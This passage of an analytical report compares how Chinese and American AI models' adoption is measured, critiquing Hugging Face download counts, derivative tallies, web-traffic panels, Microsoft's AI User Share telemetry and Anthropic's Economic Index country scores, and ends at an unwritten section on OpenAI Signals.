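Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads ranges from 17 to 56 percent, depending on the source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports 17 percent, Hugging Face's spring report 41 percent, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* 44 percent. Dividing Lambert and Brand's Chinese total by their total for all three regions gives 56 percent.

The Decoder attributes its figure to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, but the figure can't come from the study's main data. The article gives Chinese models 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion that the study counted for all models over five years. Praas and colleagues found a similar share, just over 45 percent, and trace it to the study's companion dashboard. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeat downloads by the same user.

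The spring report describes its 41 percent figure only as a share of downloads "in the past year". A summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5 percent.

| Chinese share | Source | Models | Downloads counted | Period | Chinese share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
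| 17.1% | *Economies of Open Intelligence* | All kinds, created within the period | One per user per day | August 2024–August 2025 | 52% |
| 41% | Hugging Face | Probably all kinds | Probably all requests | February 2025–February 2026 | 53% |
| 44.2% | The Decoder | All kinds, up to a year after release | All requests | 2025 | 61% |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | All requests, with spikes removed from the older data | November 2023–March 2026 | 61% |

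The last column includes only China and the United States, which shrinks the range from 39 percentage points to 9. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the total belongs to neither country. In the first row, unaffiliated individuals have 33.8 percent of downloads and groups with no national base have 23.8 percent. Lambert and Brand's total includes only models from organisations in three regions, so it excludes both of those categories.

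Repeat downloads explain much of the difference between 17 and 44 percent. Both figures cover recently released models of all kinds, over periods that overlap by about eight months. Individuals and groups without a national base account for 58 percent of downloads if each user is counted once a day, but only 21 percent if every request is counted. Repeat requests apparently go mainly to models from well-known companies, as one would expect if software tests and production servers make most of them.

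The 17 percent figure better indicates how many people chose to download a Chinese developer's model. Lambert and Brand's list is a better guide to the use of language models, because it leaves out image generators and search tools. Counting at most one download per user per day for the models on that list would be more informative than either figure.

Including older models can completely change how developers rank by downloads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published a chart of cumulative downloads that put OpenAI far ahead. Lambert and Brand traced OpenAI's lead to the inclusion of GPT-2, released in 2019. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives a more extreme example. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, while all of Qwen's models together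 had about 2.05 billion in roughly the same period. Including that model affects download totals more than including anything Google or Meta released this year.

### Comparing models of similar size and age

A new model with 400 billion parameters will look like a failure next to a small model that has been collecting downloads for two years. Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to make a fairer comparison:

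RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*10(*b*, *t*)

Here *D*(*m*, *t*) is the number of downloads model *m* had *t* days after its release. *C*10(*b*, *t*) is the tenth-highest download count at that age among models in the same size class, *b*. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than the tenth-placed model at the same age.

Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The cutoff for models of its size, 1 to 5 billion parameters, was about 24,000, so its score was 166,000 / 24,000, or 6.9. Lambert and Brand give 6.97 because they used the unrounded cutoff. After 60 days the model had 6.3 million downloads, but its score had fallen to 4.09 because the cutoff had risen to about 1.5 million.

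Using the tenth-highest download count as the baseline, instead of the average, prevents one very popular model from determining it. In this size class, a single such model can raise the average to about ten times the median.

Lambert and Brand justify the size classes by observing that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their cutoffs, which we can recover by dividing each model's downloads by its score, show that the difference between classes changes with model age. After seven days, the cutoff for models above 250 billion parameters was about 61,000, more than twice the cutoff for the 1-to-5-billion class. After 30 days, the small models' cutoff was about twice the large models', and after 180 days it was more than eight times as high. Large models get many of their downloads around launch, while small ones continue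 to accumulate them, so matching models by age matters as much as matching them by size.

The metric compares popularity well but has all the faults of the download counts it is based on. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, for a score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. Yet they list it with 16 million downloads on 23 May 2026, before it was 180 days old, so its total had grown about 25-fold in less than three months. The download data would look the same whether thousands of companies had adopted the model late or one company's servers had begun requesting its marker file all day.

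### Derivatives

The number of derivatives is a useful second signal, because someone who fine-tunes a model has at least done some work with it. Developers can name the parent model in a tag on the derivative's page, and Lambert and Brand count these tags. They include only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies that just convert a model to a format for local use.

By this count, 10 percent of new derivatives were built on Chinese models in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. The European share fell from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. Qwen alone had 69 percent in February, so all other Chinese developers together had about 1 percent.

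Uploading a derivative is free, and a script can upload hundreds. Qwen's share jumped in June 2024 mostly because of spam that had passed the filter. A minimum of six downloads is easy to meet because any automated request counts as a download.

The total also depends on how strictly one defines a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that in August Hugging Face counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes the same Hugging Face report as finding 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Four more months at that rate would bring the total to about 175,000, which is consistent with the figure of more than 170,000 in Hugging Face's autumn report, as cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging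 Face最新报告* (2026).

Derivatives can also show which models developers in a particular country build on. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 percent were based on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times report. The Chinese share had been 22 percent in 2025. These figures are good evidence of what Korean developers were experimenting with, but weaker evidence of what Korean companies had deployed, because a student's weekend project counts as much as a bank's customer-service model, and the bank would probably keep its model private.

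### Copies that Hugging Face doesn't see

Hugging Face's counts miss downloads from other platforms, and the largest gap is probably in China, where Alibaba runs its own library, ModelScope. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion that year. China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, attributes the difference to other platforms such as ModelScope and describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total (*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, 2026).

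Under that explanation, surprisingly few of the 3 billion downloads could have come from ModelScope. Praas and colleagues count more than 750 million downloads of the smaller Qwen2.5 models on Hugging Face in 2025. Adding these to the 2026 figure gives 2.8 billion from Hugging Face alone, even without Qwen's other models or earlier years. But *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) states that the 3 billion accumulated in the past six months. In that case, at least a billion must have come from elsewhere. Without Alibaba's definition of a download and the dates it used, we can't use the announcement to estimate how many downloads Hugging Face's counts miss.

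Download counts also understate use when a cloud company serves all its customers from one stored copy. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters released in December 2025, is probably an example. By January it was processing 27.2 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, but it was far less prominent in download counts. Few people have the hardware to run a model of that size.

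Downloads of a repackaged model count toward the account that repackaged it, not the original developer. Many people run models on their own computers with the application LM Studio, which offers versions compressed to use less memory. These come from the account lmstudio-community, which had 16.4 percent of downloads of recent models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A person who runs Qwen this way adds nothing to Alibaba's total unless the researcher traces the file to the original model, which the study does in only some of its charts. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face hosts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a popular format for personal computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them.

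Closed models have no downloads, so a chart that shows China with 56 percent of downloads excludes Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT. In the 2025 OpenRouter study, closed models from outside China processed about 70 percent of tokens. A download chart for the same year would have left out most of that traffic.

### Where the downloaders are

The national shares above describe where developers are based, but Hugging Face also has data on roughly where downloaders are. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes logs that record the country and the region or city of every request, a scrambled identifier for the user or internet address, and whether the request was a GET or a HEAD. An analyst could use these logs to exclude HEAD requests, which fetch no files, and to count each user once.

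Hugging Face sells these detailed logs only as an extra to organisations on one of its top subscription plans, and each organisation gets data only for its own models. Alibaba could therefore buy a record of where people download Qwen from Hugging Face, but not one for Llama.

The dashboard *Hugging Face Repository Downloads Analysis* shows aggregate downloads by country and date, and Hugging Face's spring report concludes that people tend to use models from their own region most. If so, a worldwide share is a poor estimate for any single country. A worldwide share of 41 percent for Chinese models could reflect a very high share in China and a much lower one in Europe.

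Even the full logs would show only the location of the computer that made the request, not the location of the user. If a company in Nairobi rents a server in Virginia and downloads a model to it, the request comes from the United States. Places with large cloud data centers would therefore appear to have more model users than they do.

### Whether the signals agree

Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these problems. They reply that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but their figures are detailed enough to test the claim.

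The large shift toward Chinese models appears in three imperfect measures with different faults. Chinese models accounted for 62 percent of the downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026, compared with 29 percent of all downloads before then. They made up 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. Their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter reached 72.7 percent in January 2026, up from 2.8 percent 14 months earlier.

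Developers rank differently by downloads than by usage on OpenRouter. Qwen had 46 percent of cumulative downloads and 69 percent of new derivatives, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi models together processed 58 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January. DeepSeek had the largest share, 31.1 percent, even though V3.2 was well below the RAM cutoff for its size. Llama, by contrast, had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten open models by August 2025, yet it gained another 152 million downloads between September and March.

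Model size explains much of this. DeepSeek's models are mostly too large for people to run themselves, so people use them through hosts, where OpenRouter can count the tokens. Qwen's most downloaded models are small enough to run on laptops and test systems, where OpenRouter can't count them. Downloads and tokens therefore measure largely different groups of models, and China leads on both measures because Chinese companies happen to lead in each group. If Alibaba were an American company, the same data would show the United States first in downloads and China first in tokens.

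## Website visits, apps and device telemetry

Most people who use AI do so through a chatbot's website or app, which neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face records. Firms that track web traffic and phone apps can estimate some of this use, as can Microsoft, which receives usage data from Windows computers. Claims about which chatbots people use in a given country usually come from such estimates. These estimates cover ordinary users much better than token or download counts do, but they capture very little of companies' use of models through an API.

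### Estimating visits from a sample of devices

Outsiders have to estimate how many people visit DeepSeek's website. In the RAND traffic study, Wang and Siler-Evans use data from Similarweb, a firm that collects browsing records from thousands of devices around the world and scales them up to estimate monthly visits for each site and country. Similarweb keeps the details of its sampling private, so the researchers couldn't check the data for bias.

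Suppose a country has 10 million devices on the web and the sample includes 5,000 of them, so each represents 2,000. If 20 of the sampled devices make 200 visits to DeepSeek's site in a month, the estimate is 400,000 visits. But if one person made 60 of those visits, that person accounts for 120,000 of the estimated total. When they leave the sample, DeepSeek appears to lose 30 percent of its traffic in that country. Real firms presumably use more elaborate weights, but one person can still distort an estimate based on a small sample.

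The problem is worst in small countries. The World Bank's 2024 study *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* ranked economies by visits to ChatGPT per internet user, using data from Semrush, another seller of traffic estimates. Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis came near the top. In the Microsoft technical paper *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that a few heavy users produced those results. They also object that a rate per internet user ignores the third of the world's people without reliable internet access.

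To reduce gaps in the data, RAND kept only services with more than a million visits a month, since many countries had no data for smaller ones. Its list has seven American services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and thirteen Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Tencent's Yuanbao and ByteDance's Doubao. Services from all other countries had 0.15 percent of visits worldwide, so leaving them out barely changes the global shares. It could have a larger effect on the shares for Russia, which has popular chatbots of its own.

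### Where Chinese chatbots gained visitors

Monthly visits to these sites rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the Chinese share rose from 3 percent to 13 percent in the two months around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, then fell to about 6 percent by August.

Only part of that fall came from a loss of visits to Chinese sites. Those sites had 763 million visits in February 2025, up from 136 million in December, and their 6 percent share in August amounted to about 490 million. Visits to the other sites grew from roughly 5.1 billion to 7.7 billion between February and August. If the Chinese sites had kept all 763 million visits, their share would still have fallen to 9 percent. The growth of American sites therefore explains about four of the seven points, and the loss of Chinese visits explains the other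 three.

Chinese services' share of visits varied widely between countries. It was more than 20 percent in 11 countries and more than 10 percent in 30. From 2024 to 2025 it rose in all 135 countries, including from 5.1 to 35.3 percent in Yemen and from 0.4 to 4.4 percent in the United States. The biggest gains were in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. Gains were small in most of Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia.

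These country figures pool visits from January to August 2025, so they include the weeks when millions of people were trying DeepSeek for the first time. DeepSeek's worldwide share halved between February and August, so some of the 11 countries had probably dropped below 20 percent by August. Yemen's figure may also partly reflect a small sample.

After R1's release, poorer countries tended to use Chinese chatbots more. The correlation between a country's Chinese share and its GDP per person was −0.25, up from almost zero in strength before the release. The correlation is statistically significant, but income accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries (the correlation squared). Wang and Siler-Evans also looked at prices, language support and diplomacy, and concluded that none of them explained the pattern well.

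Price helps to explain why Chinese models did better on OpenRouter than on the web. About 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and the leading Chinese chatbots also had free versions. DeepSeek's low price per token saves a lot of money for a programmer paying for an agent's millions of tokens, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing between two free websites. We therefore can't infer from the surge of Chinese models on OpenRouter in 2026 that their share of web visits also rose. RAND's series ends in August 2025, before most of that surge.

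### Phone apps

Similarweb's figures include visits from a phone's browser but not use of a chatbot's own app. To judge how much this leaves out, Wang and Siler-Evans cite two figures: about 15 percent of Claude's 18.9 million monthly users reached it through mobile apps, and ChatGPT's mobile app brought in roughly 11 percent of its revenue in the first seven months of 2025. The second figure is weak evidence, because the app's share of revenue is a poor measure of how many people use it if 98 percent of users pay nothing.

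They also checked their result against app downloads. According to the tracking firm Sensor Tower, DeepSeek made up about 9 percent of the combined installations of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini by June 2025, close to its share of web traffic. But an installation counts the same whether the person uses the app every day or deletes it after one question. Trackers that rely on Apple's and Google's stores also miss most Android phones in China, where Google's store doesn't operate.

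Leaving out apps matters far more in China than RAND's two American examples suggest. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a critique of Microsoft's figures, puts Doubao at more than 100 million daily users. Even if each of them opens it only once a day, that comes to 3 billion sessions a month. RAND counted about 490 million visits in August 2025 for all thirteen Chinese services across all 135 countries. The dates of the two figures may not match exactly, but no plausible mismatch would explain a sixfold gap.

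Adding Doubao's app to the Chinese total without adding ChatGPT's app to the American one would be just as misleading. The 93 percent figure is a sound estimate of the American share of website visits in August 2025, but it probably overstates the American share of all chatbot use, because so much Chinese use happens in apps. Leaving out apps may make little difference to estimates of use outside China, where ChatGPT's app is popular and Doubao's is not.

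The RAND study's data miss self-hosted use, so it cites a web post as a rough guide. The post covers Ollama, a program for running models locally, and reports that American and Chinese models were about equally common. It is weak evidence, because its date is eight months before the release of R1, one of the models it supposedly counted. Somebody must have revised the post later or recorded the date wrongly.

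### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Visit counts don't show how many people visited. Microsoft tries to measure users directly with its AI User Share, an estimate of the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 in a country who use AI. Microsoft starts with data from Windows computers and then makes a series of corrections, each of which can change the estimate considerably.

Misra and colleagues first find the share of Microsoft's users in each country who visit any of 19 listed AI services. They include only people who used the Microsoft product for at least 90 minutes in the month, or three minutes a day. They mention no minimum for AI use, so one visit to ChatGPT is apparently enough to make someone an AI user.

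The filter can raise the result quite a lot. If 30 of 100 users are hardly ever at their computers, and 3 of those 30 and 21 of the other 70 visited an AI site, the share is 24 percent without the filter and 30 percent with it. Microsoft filters out the 30 light users because they may do most of their browsing on another device. That is sensible, but the method then treats the other 70 as typical of everybody with a computer.

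The second step deals with people who refuse to send Microsoft usage data. Where a country's rate of consent, α, is below the world average, ᾱ, the method blends the country's raw share, γ, with the world's share, γ̄:

blended share = γ · (α/ᾱ) + γ̄ · (1 − α/ᾱ)

Suppose the world share is 15 percent and a country's rate of consent is 60 percent of the average. Blending turns a raw share of 40 percent into 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15, or 30 percent, and a raw share of 5 percent into 9 percent. It lowers the figures for countries with above-average use and raises them for the others, so AIport's complaint that blending undercounts real adoption is true only of the first group. Consent is lowest in parts of Europe, so European countries probably differ from one another more than Microsoft's ranking shows. Readers can't undo the blending because the paper's country table omits the rates of consent.

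Next, the method allows for people who have no computer. Microsoft counts active Windows devices, divides by Windows' share of computers and tablets to estimate the number of all such devices, and divides again by the working-age population. It then rescales the resulting ratio, *r*:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (*r* − *r*min) / (*r*90 − *r*min)

Here *r*min is the lowest ratio in any country and *r*90 is the ratio at the 90th percentile. If these are 0.02 and 0.82, a country with 0.42 devices per person gets a factor of 0.55. The country with 0.82 gets a factor of 1, as though everyone there had a computer, and the country with 0.02 gets 0.1, five times its actual ratio. The factor is therefore an index of where a country stands relative to others, although Misra and colleagues describe it as the percentage of people with a desktop device. If computers became more common in the countries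 near the top, Kenya's factor would fall even if nothing had changed in Kenya.

Multiplying the blended share by the device factor gives the share of people who use AI on a computer. For example, if the blended share is 30 percent and the device factor is 0.5, then 15 percent of people use AI on a computer.

The largest correction is for phones, which Microsoft's data hardly cover. The method takes the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country from StatCounter, a firm that measures web use, and assumes that the same ratio holds for users of AI. With a desktop share *d* and a mobile factor *m*, the estimated mobile share is *m*·*d*. Some people use AI on both kinds of device, so the method subtracts an overlap:

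AI User Share = *d* + *m*·*d* − *d* · (*m*·*d*)

If the desktop share is 15 percent and the mobile factor is 1.2, the mobile share is 18 percent. Adding the two shares and subtracting their overlap (0.15 × 0.18, or 2.7 percent) gives an AI User Share of 30.3 percent. Halving the mobile factor to 0.6, a number unrelated to AI, would lower the AI User Share by a quarter, to 22.7 percent.

The overlap is also uncertain. Multiplying the two shares is correct only if using AI on a computer and using it on a phone are independent, but someone who uses ChatGPT at work is more likely than someone who doesn't to have it on their phone. If all the desktop users in the example also used AI on a phone, the total would be 18 percent, not 30.3. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to cause a slight overestimate, though the overestimate could be larger.

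To limit extreme values, the method replaces a country's mobile ratio with the regional average when the ratio is more than 1.8 times that average. As a result, a country that relies more on phones can get a lower AI User Share. For example, in a region with an average ratio of 1, a country with a desktop share of 10 percent and a ratio of 1.7 keeps its ratio and gets an AI User Share of 25.3 percent. The method gives a country with the same desktop share and a ratio of 1.9 the average ratio of 1, which lowers its AI User Share to 19 percent. The rule is most likely to affect countries where few people own computers, which are the ones where phones matter most.

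The corrections also complicate one of the paper's main findings, a correlation of 0.83 between countries' ranks in AI use and in GDP per person. The method multiplies by a measure of computers, and rich countries have more computers, so some of the correlation comes from the formula. There is surely a real relationship as well, but its strength is hard to judge from these data.

### The latest country figures

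Microsoft now updates the estimates every quarter. The table's figures for the first half of 2025 are from Misra and colleagues, those for the second half from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures are from press reports of Microsoft's September release. The Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported those for the world, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported those for South Korea and the United States in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

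| AI User Share (%) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

IT之家 gives 70.1 percent as the second-quarter rate of generative AI use in the United Arab Emirates, but that is the first-quarter figure. The Emirati newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), confirms that the second-quarter figure is 73.3 percent.

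Changes within a country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. If the mobile factor for South Korea is too high, it inflates the country's figure by a similar proportion in every period. That could easily explain a difference of a few points between South Korea and France, but not why South Korea's figure rose by more than half in about a year. However, the trends come from desktop use, so if people in a country moved from ChatGPT's website to its phone app, Microsoft would see AI use fall even if people used AI just as much.

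Microsoft's 2025 paper covers 147 economies but has enough data for individual estimates in only 111. It puts the rest into regional groups and gives each member the group's figure. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has the same 8.71 percent as Niger, Mali and Sierra Leone.

The grouping produces some strange results when the paper divides by internet access, such as 55 percent of internet users in Burundi using AI, a higher rate than in Norway. The 55 percent is the East African group's share, 6.37 percent, divided by the fraction of Burundians who are online, which must be about 11.6 percent. If Burundi's internet access is well below the group's, its AI use is probably below the group's share too, and the high figure comes from combining the group's AI use with one country's internet access.

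Such details are lost when the figures are republished. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes the data for the second half of 2025 and describes them as the share of people who used "a website or app". It does include Microsoft's warning that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain.

### DeepSeek's 89 percent share in China

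Microsoft has also used its telemetry to estimate the market share of a single chatbot, DeepSeek. For the second half of 2025, it reported shares of 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It doesn't say whether these are shares of users or of visits.

Microsoft's figure of an 89 percent share for DeepSeek in China can't be right for the whole chatbot market. QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, counted 382 million monthly active users for Doubao in May 2026 and 130 million for DeepSeek. (Monthly active users are the distinct people or accounts that used a service at least once in the month.) Those counts are about half a year later than Microsoft's, and Doubao may have grown a lot in between. But if DeepSeek already had 130 million users in late 2025, an 89 percent share would leave only 16 million for all its competitors together,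 and Doubao would have needed to grow more than twentyfold by May. That can't have happened if AIport's figure of more than 100 million daily users for Doubao is even roughly right for late 2025.

The simplest explanation is that Microsoft didn't measure Doubao. The list of services in the 2025 paper includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, Kimi or Yuanbao, all of which RAND tracked. For example, if DeepSeek had the 130 million users QuestMobile reported and the other listed services had 16 million in total, DeepSeek's share would be 89 percent. Adding Doubao's 382 million users would cut it to 25 percent.

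In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft still refers readers to the 2025 paper for its method, so there is no sign that it has changed the list. The list includes local services from Russia (Alice and GigaChat) and South Korea (CLOVA X), which makes the absence of China's most popular chatbot harder to understand.

Two other weaknesses may have added to the error. Microsoft observes computers, so if Doubao's users are mostly on phones, its share would look too small even if it were on the list. The paper's mobile factor wouldn't correct this, because it scales up all AI use in a country by the same amount, which leaves each chatbot's share unchanged. Microsoft also has limited data from China, and the Windows users who share data there may favour different chatbots from everybody else. However, the names missing from the list are enough to explain the 89 percent without either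 weakness.

The omission also affects Microsoft's estimate of how many people in China use AI. The 2025 paper gives two figures, 15.4 percent in its country table and 20 percent, or 195 million people, in its chart of recent months. The table averages data back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's release, so the figures don't contradict each other. But the 382 million people QuestMobile counted for Doubao alone would be about 39 percent of China's working-age population. QuestMobile's count is more recent, which explains some of the difference. It may also include teenagers and pensioners, and count people with two phones twice.

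China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so if Microsoft's estimate for China is 10 points too low, its estimate for the world is almost 2 points too low. That is more than the growth Microsoft reported for either of the first two quarters of 2026.

Misra and colleagues use China to show how quickly their measure responds, because China's AI User Share more than doubled after DeepSeek released R1. Some of that increase may have come from people who already used Doubao or Kimi, since Microsoft's data would have first counted a regular Doubao user as an AI user when they tried DeepSeek. RAND found that visits to other Chinese chatbots kept rising after R1 appeared, so DeepSeek did add to total use, but the additional visits may have come from people who already used chatbots.

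### When a VPN changes the user's country

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a person's internet traffic through a server that may be in another country. People use VPNs to reach chatbots that are blocked or unavailable where they live. To the chatbot's website, someone in Shanghai who connects through Singapore appears to be in Singapore.

VPNs distort location data most in the countries where the choice between American and Chinese models attracts the most attention. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so most people who use it there need a VPN, while DeepSeek's users don't. If the VPN users appear to be in other countries, the data for their own country overstate DeepSeek's share. Microsoft put that share at 43 percent in Russia, or 43 DeepSeek users for every 57 users of other chatbots. If VPNs had hidden half of the people who used other chatbots, the true ratio would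 have been 43 to 114, and DeepSeek's share 27 percent. There is no good estimate of the proportion hidden, so 43 percent is best read as an upper limit as far as VPNs are concerned, although thin data could also have made it too low.

Wang and Siler-Evans note that ChatGPT's global traffic kept growing with almost no disruption when its service in China ended in July 2024. This could mean that ChatGPT had few users in China, or that its users there were already using VPNs and continued to do so.

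Countries that host many VPN servers have the opposite problem. Suppose Microsoft observes 100,000 people in a small country, of whom 40 percent use AI. Another 10,000 people elsewhere appear to be in the country because they use VPNs, and since many of them got the VPN to reach a chatbot, 90 percent use AI. The country's measured share of AI users rises to 44.5 percent. The same 10,000 people would make no visible difference in the United States.

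VPNs may distort the figure for Singapore, which is a major centre for data traffic and has the second-highest share in the world. We can't tell, because Misra and colleagues don't explain how Microsoft decides which country a computer is in. If Microsoft uses the region that the owner chose when setting up Windows, a VPN changes nothing. If it uses the internet address, the VPN's location replaces the user's, and the paper describes no correction. RAND's figures have the same uncertainty because Similarweb keeps its methods private.

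VPNs can also distort the country figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own services, so those figures may not be an independent check on this error.

### Assistants inside phones and other apps

People increasingly use AI inside other apps. They ask Meta's assistant a question in WhatsApp or have Microsoft's Copilot rewrite a paragraph in Word. RAND counts visits to meta.ai and copilot.microsoft.com, so it records neither of these uses. Its counts probably understate Meta's and Microsoft's usage more than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's users mostly go to ChatGPT itself.

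Phone makers' choices matter in the same way. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributes this partly to promotion by Huawei and deals with telecom companies. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that in many places DeepSeek's popularity coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei.

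That correlation doesn't prove that the phones caused the popularity. Chinese phones sell well in countries with low incomes and in some of the countries that American AI companies don't serve, and both conditions would favour a free Chinese chatbot even if no phone came with one. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from Windows computers, which don't record what anyone does on a Huawei phone. If the default assistant is important, Microsoft is counting only the part of DeepSeek's use that happens on computers, and its figures for Africa could be much too low.

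Researchers would need data from the phones to measure how often people use Huawei's assistant. Huawei could count how often people open it, and a firm like QuestMobile could estimate this from a sample, at least if the assistant is a separate app. Domain lookup records, which show that a device asked for a particular server's address, might detect an assistant that contacts DeepSeek directly.

None of this works if the phone maker runs DeepSeek's open-weight model on its own servers. The phone then contacts only the phone maker, so even an accurate user count from DeepSeek leaves out people who use the model this way. QuestMobile's figure of 130 million also leaves them out, because it counts people who opened DeepSeek's app. A person who uses a DeepSeek model through another company's app counts as that company's user, so the number of people using DeepSeek's models in China could be well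 above 130 million even though DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market is far below 89 percent.

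## Usage figures that AI companies publish

The company that runs a chatbot has a record of every conversation, while outsiders have to estimate the chatbot's use from samples of devices. For each request, the company can log the account and its plan, the internet address, the token counts, the text and the model version that answered. These logs can connect a model version to a person's location, which website panels and download counts cannot do.

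The developer sees less when a request comes through its API. If the Berlin company that makes the letter-drafting assistant bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would receive requests from the company's server. It wouldn't know that the person typing was in Nairobi unless the text revealed it.

Developers publish little of what they log. The most detailed figures by country are in Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI's Signals data series.

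### The Anthropic Economic Index

The first edition with country figures was *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). It used a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai from 4 to 11 August 2025, all from the Free and Pro plans. Anthropic assigned each conversation to a country by its internet address and then compared the country's use with its population aged 15 to 64:

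usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

Anthropic scored each country by dividing its share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. Israel had the highest score, 7, meaning its share of conversations was seven times its share of that population. Singapore scored 4.57, the United States 3.62, Germany 1.84, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

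Anthropic evidently calculated its scores without counting people in China and other countries where Claude isn't available. India had 7.2 percent of conversations and a score of 0.27, so it must have had about 27 percent of the population Anthropic used, but it has less than a fifth of the world's working-age people. Including every country would raise all the scores by roughly 40 percent and put Israel at about 10.

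The index is also relative, so a country's score can fall while its use grows. If the country that scored 7 doubled its use while use everywhere else tripled, its share of conversations would drop from 0.7 to 0.47 percent, and its score would drop to 4.7.

Sampling error is small for large countries but not for small ones. Anthropic ranks only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. For a country with exactly 200, the margin of error from chance alone is about 14 percent in either direction, and the true margin is probably wider because one person can supply several conversations.

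Anthropic removes conversations that its location provider traces to VPNs or hosting companies. Singapore still ranked second in Anthropic's data after this filtering, so VPN traffic probably isn't the main reason it ranks second in Microsoft's telemetry. But the filter misses VPNs that the provider doesn't recognise, and it excludes real users who connect through recognised ones.

Researchers with access to the log can also find problems that an outside estimate would miss. Utah had the second-highest score in the United States, after Washington, DC, but Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's use might come from coordinated abuse. They concluded that this didn't drive their results. They had already excluded conversations flagged as possible safety violations, which is reasonable in a study of the economy but removes some of the use that a risk assessor would most want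 to see.

Results from a single week also depend on the time of year. Early August is holiday time in much of Europe, which may have lowered the scores of France and Germany. Between the next two samples, from November 2025 and 5 to 12 February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) attributed part of the fall to students being on winter break.

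That edition also reported that the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of "per-capita usage", up from 45 percent. Anthropic evidently added up the countries' usage rates, so Monaco's rate counts as much as India's, and the figure is not a share of all conversations. For example, if three countries have scores of 7, 2 and 1, the first has 70 percent of per-capita usage whatever its population. The increase suggests that the gap between countries that use Claude heavily and those that use it lightly widened slightly, although three points is a small change between two one-week samples.

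In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with a sample of conversations from every day, which should reduce the effect of holidays. It also added Cowork, a product people use for longer tasks. The edition covers hours of the day, occupations and types of output, but doesn't update the country scores. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update. The series is therefore better suited to tracking slow changes than to tracking a market in which a new model can take the lead within a week.

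### OpenAI Signals

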